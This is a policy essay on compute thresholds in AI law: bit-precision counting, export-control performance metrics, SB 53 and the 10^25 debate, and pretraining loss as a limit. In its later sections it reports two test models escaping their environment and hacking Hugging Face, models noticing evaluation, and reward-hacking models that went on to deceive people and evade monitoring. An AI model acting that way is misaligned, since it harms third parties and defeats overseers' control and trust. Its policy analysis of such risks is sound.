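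An early attempt to measure the loss was *Scaling Laws for Precision*, which Kumar and colleagues published in November 2024. They ran more than 465 training runs at different precisions and found that shorter numbers had roughly the same effect as removing parameters from the model. In simplified form, their formula is:

effective parameters = P × (1 − e^(−b/γ))

Here P is the actual number of parameters, b is the number of bits and γ is a constant fitted to the experiments. With an illustrative γ of 2.5, a model's effective parameter count is 99.8% of P at 16 bits, 96% at 8 and 80% at 4. Halving the bits from 16 to 8 would therefore reduce the effective count by about 4%, whereas under bit-weighting each operation would count for only half as much. But the largest models in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, and its estimate that 7 or 8 bits is the most efficient precision for training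 predates newer 4-bit methods.

Developers have since tested shorter numbers at much larger scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits, and reported that in its trial runs the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly at 4 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58%, and the same model trained at 8 bits scored 62.62%.

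The rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for both models. Bit-weighting would put the 4-bit run roughly a quarter lower, rather than half, because NVIDIA kept about a sixth of the main layers at 16 bits. Equal counting fits the test scores much better. But the 4-bit model's error in predicting text was about 1 to 1.5% higher, so the shorter numbers did make it slightly less accurate. NVIDIA also has an interest in showing that 4-bit training works, because it sells chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic.

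These results suggest that, at the precisions developers now use, capability follows the number of operations more closely than the number of bits. In the table's example, the two models trained on 8 trillion tokens would probably be about equally good, and the one trained on 16 trillion would be better. A bit-weighted law would let a developer halve its legal total by moving from 16 to 8 bits, with almost no loss of capability. If the whole industry moved from 16 to 4 bits, the number of operations allowed below the threshold would quadruple without any change to the law.

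Bit length isn't a good measure of the information in each operation, either. NVIDIA's format stores a shared scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which reduces rounding errors. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores one for every 32. In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, training with MXFP4 took 36% more tokens to reach the same error. Yet both formats count as 4 bits, and including the scaling factors would make them 4.5 and 4.25 bits, a difference of only 6%.

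Equal counting will work less well if developers adopt much shorter numbers. With 1-bit numbers, a model might need many more operations to learn the same things, so its total would exaggerate its capability. A regulator could give less weight to operations on numbers below a certain length, once there is evidence for what the weight should be. Neither rule fits brain-inspired chips, which compute with irregular electrical spikes that don't correspond to floating-point operations (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, 2026).

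### How export controls measured computers before

American officials had weighted operations by bit length long before they regulated AI chips. The United States coordinates its export controls with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 40 members in 2006. For more than a decade before that, they had measured computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the method. For each part of the computer that does arithmetic, an exporter multiplied its speed by a factor for the length of the numbers:

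L = 1/3 + bits/96

A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, a 32-bit operation two thirds and a 16-bit operation one half. The exporter then added up the speeds of the parts, usually counting only a fraction of the speed of every part after the fastest. If the parts shared memory, for example, that fraction was normally 75%.

This formula became less accurate as makers of ordinary processors added instructions for sound and video that handled several short numbers at once. Suppose a processor could do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time. It would score 1 for the 64-bit operation and 2 for the four 16-bit operations, each counted as 1/2, and the formula used the higher score. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such instructions could make a computer look up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was. TPP avoids this problem because it gives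 64 in both cases.

Officials also had to keep raising the thresholds as computers became faster. The main threshold rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, and several more increases followed. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as the agency was then called, cited technological changes when it made a licence exception available for certain microprocessors of 6,500 MTOPS or more.

Officials failed to update at least one related number. The rules exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special licensing procedure. When the main threshold was 260, this helped exporters of computers between 260 and 500. Once the threshold was 2,000, every computer that needed a licence was too fast for the exemption. The bureau acknowledged in 2006 that officials had repeatedly overlooked the exemption limit when they raised the main threshold.

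In April 2006 the bureau replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP) for complete computers, although some rules on microprocessors continued to use CTP. The new formula is:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the speed of each processor in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The main threshold was 0.75. A computer with vector processors would reach it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and one with other processors at 2.5 trillion.

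Officials deliberately left arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits out of APP. They wanted to control the supercomputers that mattered most for national security, and 64-bit arithmetic separated those from clusters of cheap processors. That choice made APP almost useless for AI chips. A processor without 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. If it performed 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, its TPP would be 16,000. The H100 has 64-bit arithmetic but runs it at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

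Changing the formula also meant converting the old thresholds. For several of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security found a chip whose CTP was close to the limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 processor, became an APP of 0.00001. A different chip with the same CTP could have produced a different limit. For car emissions, European officials avoided this problem by converting each manufacturer's target separately.

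The weight of a 16-bit operation has therefore varied a great deal between official measures:

| Measure | What it applies to | Weight of a 16-bit operation, if a 64-bit one is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CTP | Computers until 2006, and some microprocessors | 1/2 |
| APP | Computers from 2006 | 0 |
| TPP | AI chips | 1/4 |
| EU guidelines | Training of AI models | 1 |

The same hardware can rank quite differently under each formula, which is tool drift. But the changes in formula also reflect a shift in what officials were looking for. APP suited the search for scientific supercomputers and became a poor choice when the search turned to AI chips.

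### From single chips to data centres

The current rules on AI chips began in October 2022. A year later, the government replaced the original four-part description of the most powerful chips with a simpler one, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. In the February 2025 version, the main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. NVIDIA's older A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above that threshold.

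The category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. This second test makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling several small chips instead of a large one. Suppose a manufacturer divides a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 2,000, but its density is still 7.5, so the controls apply. Dividing the original into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,500, below the 1,600 minimum.

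Two rules from 2026 use TPP for other decisions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed licensing for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials would review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000, its memory could transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter met several other conditions. The memory limit covers memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure, and a chip can't use its full speed if data arrives too slowly.

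The bureau named two chips that qualified, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a company that installs data-centre hardware, lists their TPP as 15,832 and 20,800. The MI325X is 1% below the limit, so a small error in its stated speed could change whether it qualifies. For these exports, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the TPP, so the bureau no longer relies on the manufacturer's documents alone. Regulators have no comparable test for a developer's training compute.

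For each product, the rule also caps the total TPP sent to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. This treats TPP as an amount that officials can add up across thousands of chips.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing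 controls by renting chips in other countries.

Under the new threshold, data centres that share work and data as a single system count together, even if they are in different places. An operator with several sites therefore has to determine whether they are linked before adding up their TPP. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on how sites are counted and on the threshold itself. The rule that sets the threshold also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American companies.

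Weighting operations by bit length makes more sense for chip export controls than for a limit on training compute. When a company exports a chip, nobody knows which precision its users will choose, and total processing performance (TPP) gives the H100 the same score at 16 and 8 bits. After a training run, the developer knows the precision, and the remaining question is how capable the model is.

Changing the numeric precision can therefore move a company across one kind of threshold but not the other. The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 16 bits, but just over six months at 8 bits. A company that used them for nine months would stay below the EU's threshold at 16 bits and cross it at 8 bits, although its TPP would be the same.

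## When the count is right but no longer tracks capability

Even if every developer counted operations the same way and made no mistakes, the total would become a poorer guide to a model's abilities each year. This proxy drift occurs because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, and because they improve a model's answers with computation it performs after training, which no threshold counts.

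### More capability from each operation

A better design lets a model learn the same things in fewer steps, and cleaner data reduces the steps wasted on useless text. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill with a fraction of the computation used in pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

Researchers sometimes express the combined effect as "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor. Suppose the factor triples in a year. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American states' threshold of 10^26, then produces a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 the year before. To keep covering models of the same capability, a legislature would have to lower its threshold to 3.3 × 10^25.

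Outsiders can't measure this factor well because they would need the operation counts of successive models, which the large companies usually keep secret. The recent figures measure related things. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024. But larger training runs also raise the score, as does the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer.

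Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a newer estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, the average error of its base models in predicting text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in measured capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. It would therefore be wrong to read the faster fall in loss as a four- to tenfold gain in efficiency.

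Two other estimates are closer to the efficiency factor but rest on personal judgement. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms. If progress follows the logarithm of effective compute and training runs grow fourfold a year, a share of 60% implies that efficiency grows eightfold a year, while 80% implies 256-fold. Vladimir Nesov guesses, in the discussion under the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that methods new in 2026 give about three times the effective compute.

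The companies have better evidence but rarely let anyone publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic has since released figures that bear on reinforcement learning, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, so the gains probably came from later training. The scores show that pretraining is an incomplete guide to capability, but not how many operations the later training took or how much each one added.

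### Computation after training

A model can also improve on its first answer by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model using these methods might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers at once. The paper gives no measured case of this hundredfold difference.

Adding the computation used for one answer to the training total would barely change it. A model with 200 billion parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens and makes 100 attempts, the answer takes 4 × 10^18, ten thousand times as much. That is still less than a millionth of the 9.6 × 10^24 operations used to train the model in the earlier example.

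Adding up the computation for all the answers would mostly measure popularity. At a billion short answers a day, the same model would pass 10^25 operations in 25 days, while an identical copy with few users might never reach that total. A limit on the computation per answer would follow capability more closely. But customers often decide how long the model reasons, so one model could be within the limit for one customer and over it for another. A developer that publishes its model's parameters also can't know what others will do with it.

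For these reasons, a rule about inference would probably have to regulate the companies that run models as well as those that train them. *Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. None of them is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### Anthropic's disclosure

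On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much computation the company's models take. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training.

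The statement covers most of Anthropic's released models, but McCandlish did not say which, so the strongest may have taken more compute. Nesov thinks this is possible for Mythos and Fable, the company's largest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's total computing power, that Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The statement also doesn't cover unreleased models. Anthropic's newest internal model scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

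McCandlish also didn't say how the operations were counted, so a total slightly under 10^26 by one method could be over it by another. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and later training, and another model used a quarter as many to write private training data for it. The European Commission's guidelines would count both, for a total of 1.13 × 10^26. A company could also halve the total for an 8-bit run by converting it to 16-bit operations, so that 1.8 × 10^26 became 9 × 10^25. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and these doubts would matter less for the models that used considerably less than 10^26.

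Even with these gaps, the disclosure is good evidence that the link between compute and capability has weakened. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations. In 2026, some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), mainly discusses whether companies should limit pretraining loss. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use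 so much of it. A company could therefore keep buying more chips while the number of operations legally counted for each model stayed about the same.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left a serious incident outside the rules. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger California's law and that OpenAI disclosed it itself.

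The public evidence suggests that the models' stage of development and the kind of harm, rather than the compute threshold, kept SB 53 from applying. OpenAI afterwards asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. If the two models had been under 10^26 operations, they would not have been frontier models, and OpenAI's amendment would not have covered them. Still, without their training compute, nobody can rule out that the threshold mattered too.

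Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the governor vetoed SB 1047 and then signed a narrower law, which Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers a mistake in light of the hack. In November, a state review recommended independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the review, cites dozens of recent incidents, including escapes from testing environments, but doesn't mention the compute threshold. Lowering that threshold would not by itself bring internal testing under the law.

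### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 operations, which McCandlish describes as a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for federal legislation. On 30 November David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised the proposed 10^25 threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations leading models take, and that it would burden small firms with costs that rich companies can easily absorb. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, keeps the threshold at 10^26.

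McCandlish's disclosure supports Anthropic's claim that the 10^26 threshold misses capable models, but SB 53 can still cover the developers of those models, because a single model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer. According to the California State Assembly analysis, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each released model. If training Fable took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic must already publish the framework, and its smaller models are probably exempt only from the individual reports.

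The law's larger gap concerns companies whose models all stay under 10^26. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of that compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the closed frontier had six or seven months earlier. A threshold of 10^25 would be much closer to the compute used for models like DeepSeek's, although V4-Pro could fall on either side of it.

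Sacks's figure of 10^27 is plausible for the largest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that it roughly matches Epoch AI's long-term trend and Greenblatt's guess about Mythos. But it doesn't fit the frontier-advancing Claude models that McCandlish described. If one of them took 8 × 10^25 operations, the proposed line would be an eighth of that model's computation, rather than a hundredth. The most capable models are no longer quite the same group as those trained with the most computation, and Sacks compares the line only with the models that used the most computation.

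His argument about cost is stronger. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations at 16 bits takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers. If a federal law defined a large developer as California does, by annual revenue of more than $500 million, a start-up below that revenue would not have the heavier duties, however big its model was. The objection therefore applies mainly to a law that uses compute alone.

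McCandlish says the lower line could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their figures. This makes it less likely that Anthropic designed the proposal to escape regulation. Sacks's worry about competition remains, since a company of Anthropic's size can pay for many more reports than a new rival can.

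### Which way the number should move

Even if Congress chose the right number, it would soon have to raise or lower that number, depending on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of its time, Congress should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If it is meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger, Congress should lower the threshold, since developers can reach that level with fewer operations each year.

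Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold a year, close to the recent rate that Erben and colleagues give, and efficiency triples. Two thresholds that both start at 10^26 then quickly move apart:

| | Tied to the largest runs | Tied to a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| After one year | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

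After two years, one is more than a hundred times the other. This helps explain why experts recommend opposite changes from the same trends. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants American law to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. The EU's Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the number. California's law is about catastrophic risks, meaning harms that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a model that could cause such harm doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one.

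A fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss some that it should cover. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. That would make the American category far larger than its drafters intended, yet some of the most capable models might still be outside it.

### Who may change it

The EU has the most direct power to revise its threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change it by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, so the Commission can react in months if it chooses to. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

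California's legislature kept the power to update the definitions in SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them, but it can only recommend. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that there is "no guarantee" the thresholds will keep up with new training techniques. Two earlier proposals would have delegated the updates, but neither became law. California Legislature records show that SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) describes a draft of SB 53 that let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer.

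The faster efficiency improves, the more outdated a threshold becomes during a slow amendment process. If California takes 18 months to turn a recommendation into an amendment and efficiency triples each year, the new number will already be about five times too high for a law aimed at a fixed capability. But developers have to plan large runs in advance, and an official who could change the number at any time might bring a run under the law after the developer had rented the chips. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the current combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for its clear scope.

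Indexing would avoid both the slow legislature and the official's discretion. A law could set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run, recalculated each year. But developers usually keep their training compute secret. The threshold would be 10^26 if the largest run was Greenblatt's 10^27, but just under 10^25 if the largest run was just under 10^26. The regulated companies would control the data that set their own limit, as European carmakers did in 2020. An index would also be unsuitable if the law was meant to limit a fixed danger, since the threshold would rise as training runs grew. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, regularly update a definition based on capabilities instead. That would avoid this problem but give up the simplicity of a count.

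The California State Assembly added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier version of the state's bill to spare smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit, and better algorithms don't change how anyone measures it, but it doesn't measure danger. A company with $5 billion from investors and no sales would fall below the threshold, whatever its model could do.

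The two tests work better together, because a revenue test lets a legislature set a low compute threshold without covering small firms. If efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress, which would give lawmakers time to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. A threshold that misses capable models also deprives the state of some of the information it needs to correct the threshold.

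A regulator with the power to revise the number could still give developers reasonable certainty by publishing each change a year before it takes effect and applying it only to runs that begin after it does. The threshold would always be somewhat out of date, by a factor of three if efficiency triples during the year of notice, but that seems better than a number that can change mid-run or one that stays at 10^26 until the legislature amends it.

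## Measuring the model instead of the computation

A regulator could measure the trained model instead of counting the operations used to train it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without adding operations, so a limit on loss could cover the Claude models that Anthropic says advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

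### What pretraining loss measures

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but has had no later training. For any piece of text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

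L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is the pretraining loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it had to guess between two equally likely tokens each time. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. Better models score lower on both measures, so a limit on loss would be a minimum, like the 16 cubits for a bare patch in a vineyard. A developer would comply by staying above it.

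overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses in Pachocki's essay: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of the typical probability of the right token, that is a rise from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Very large differences in ability can therefore correspond to small differences in loss.

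### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models to notice more often that someone is testing them. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that now read the reasoning a model writes before answering. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

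The companies may have little time to decide. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

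The later rate may not last, however. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model it finished around March 2026. On this view, much of the fast decline came from OpenAI catching up. The figures fit this fairly well, since the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

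*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in his measure. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't show which dangerous abilities to test for, the measure doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, such as a random password in a program. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only a tenth if it is 0.20.

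### How the loss depends on the test

The comparison problem begins with tokens. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of English text, where a byte is usually one character:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Total loss over the text | 225 | 225 |
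| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Both models predict the text equally well, but A's tokenizer cuts it into smaller pieces, so the same total loss is spread over more tokens. If the limit were a minimum loss of 1.0 per token, only A would break it. B's developer could keep a better model within the limit by using longer tokens. Davidmanheim points out that this affects real companies, since Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and so look closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this isn't hard.

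They are right about the arithmetic. The tester adds up the loss for the whole text, divides by ln 2 to convert it to bits, and divides by the number of bytes:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

For both models, that is 225 ÷ 693, or 0.325. Nobody can change this figure just by dividing the same total among fewer tokens.

The correction may matter even within OpenAI's series. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the published losses may not account for this. The loss fell only from about 0.91 to 0.90 between those models. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss would be 0.96 in the new units, and the improvement would be about 0.055 instead of less than 0.01. The decline before 2026 would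 then be steeper than METR's line, and the acceleration would be smaller.

Bits per byte doesn't make results from different texts comparable, though. Computer code, with its many fixed phrases, is easier to predict than conversation. The alphabet matters too, because a Hebrew letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding and an English letter takes one. The tester also has to decide how much earlier text the model may see. A model that reads a long program from the beginning can predict its later lines better than one that gets the program in short pieces.

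A model's training data affects the result too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the researchers combined training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rather than by their loss on one fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. They found that better data had improved efficiency twelvefold and better models 3.7-fold. Loss on a fixed text could therefore mislead a regulator about the main source of progress in their experiments.

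This is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's test, which uses only code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code than older ones, so they might improve more on this test than in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence against this. He tested the base models of 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to his conclusions. But individual datasets agreed less well, and he didn't have OpenAI's models or its code.

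Contamination is another problem. If the test text or a close copy of it is in the training data, the model can predict it partly from memorization, which lowers its loss without any gain in ability. Testing on a company's private code gives some protection, because outsiders can't have trained on it. But the company itself might have, and even if it keeps certain files out of training, other files by the same programmers may contain nearly the same lines. Ivanov avoided the most direct form of contamination by using only text published after the models' training data ended.

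Anthropic has now published its own losses, but each company measures on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A reader can compare how fast the two companies' figures fall, but cannot tell which company has the lower loss.

### Kaplan's reply

In the reply to Pachocki that accompanied Anthropic's losses on 4 December, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

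The first is that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the scores he gives for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capabilities index, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives their losses. Epoch AI has scored the same models on the index that Anthropic's is based on:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score (90% interval) |
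|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic has an interest in the debate, but Epoch AI's scores rank the four models in the same order, and the intervals for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap. Pachocki writes in the essay itself that reasoning before an answer doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

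#### Making the loss worse on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could raise its figure at almost no cost, for example by adjusting how it trains, without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives some real words a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite even though it could be extremely capable.

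A less obvious trick would be enough to make a model look worse. Suppose a base model has an average loss of 0.69, and its developer makes it assign one token in every hundred a probability 22,000 times lower than before. The loss on each of those tokens rises by about 10, because ln 22,000 is about 10, so the average rises to 0.79. The model would seem to have lost most of a year's progress at the 2026 rate, although it predicts the other 99 tokens in every hundred as well as before.

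Carmakers had a similar incentive in 2020, when high emissions figures earned them easier targets. In the discussion under his post, Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training programs and datasets. The auditors could also give the model a little extra training to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. These checks would probably expose blatant cheating.

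Some cases would remain unclear, such as a model that does worse on the standard test because it was trained to predict several tokens at once. A company could also stop pretraining at 0.72, report that figure, and then train the model on more ordinary text under the name of later training. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify which version of the model the limit applies to, just as compute rules must specify which training they count.

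#### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

The third objection is that companies would respond to a cap by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that the company believes flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in November 2025 research that models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring.

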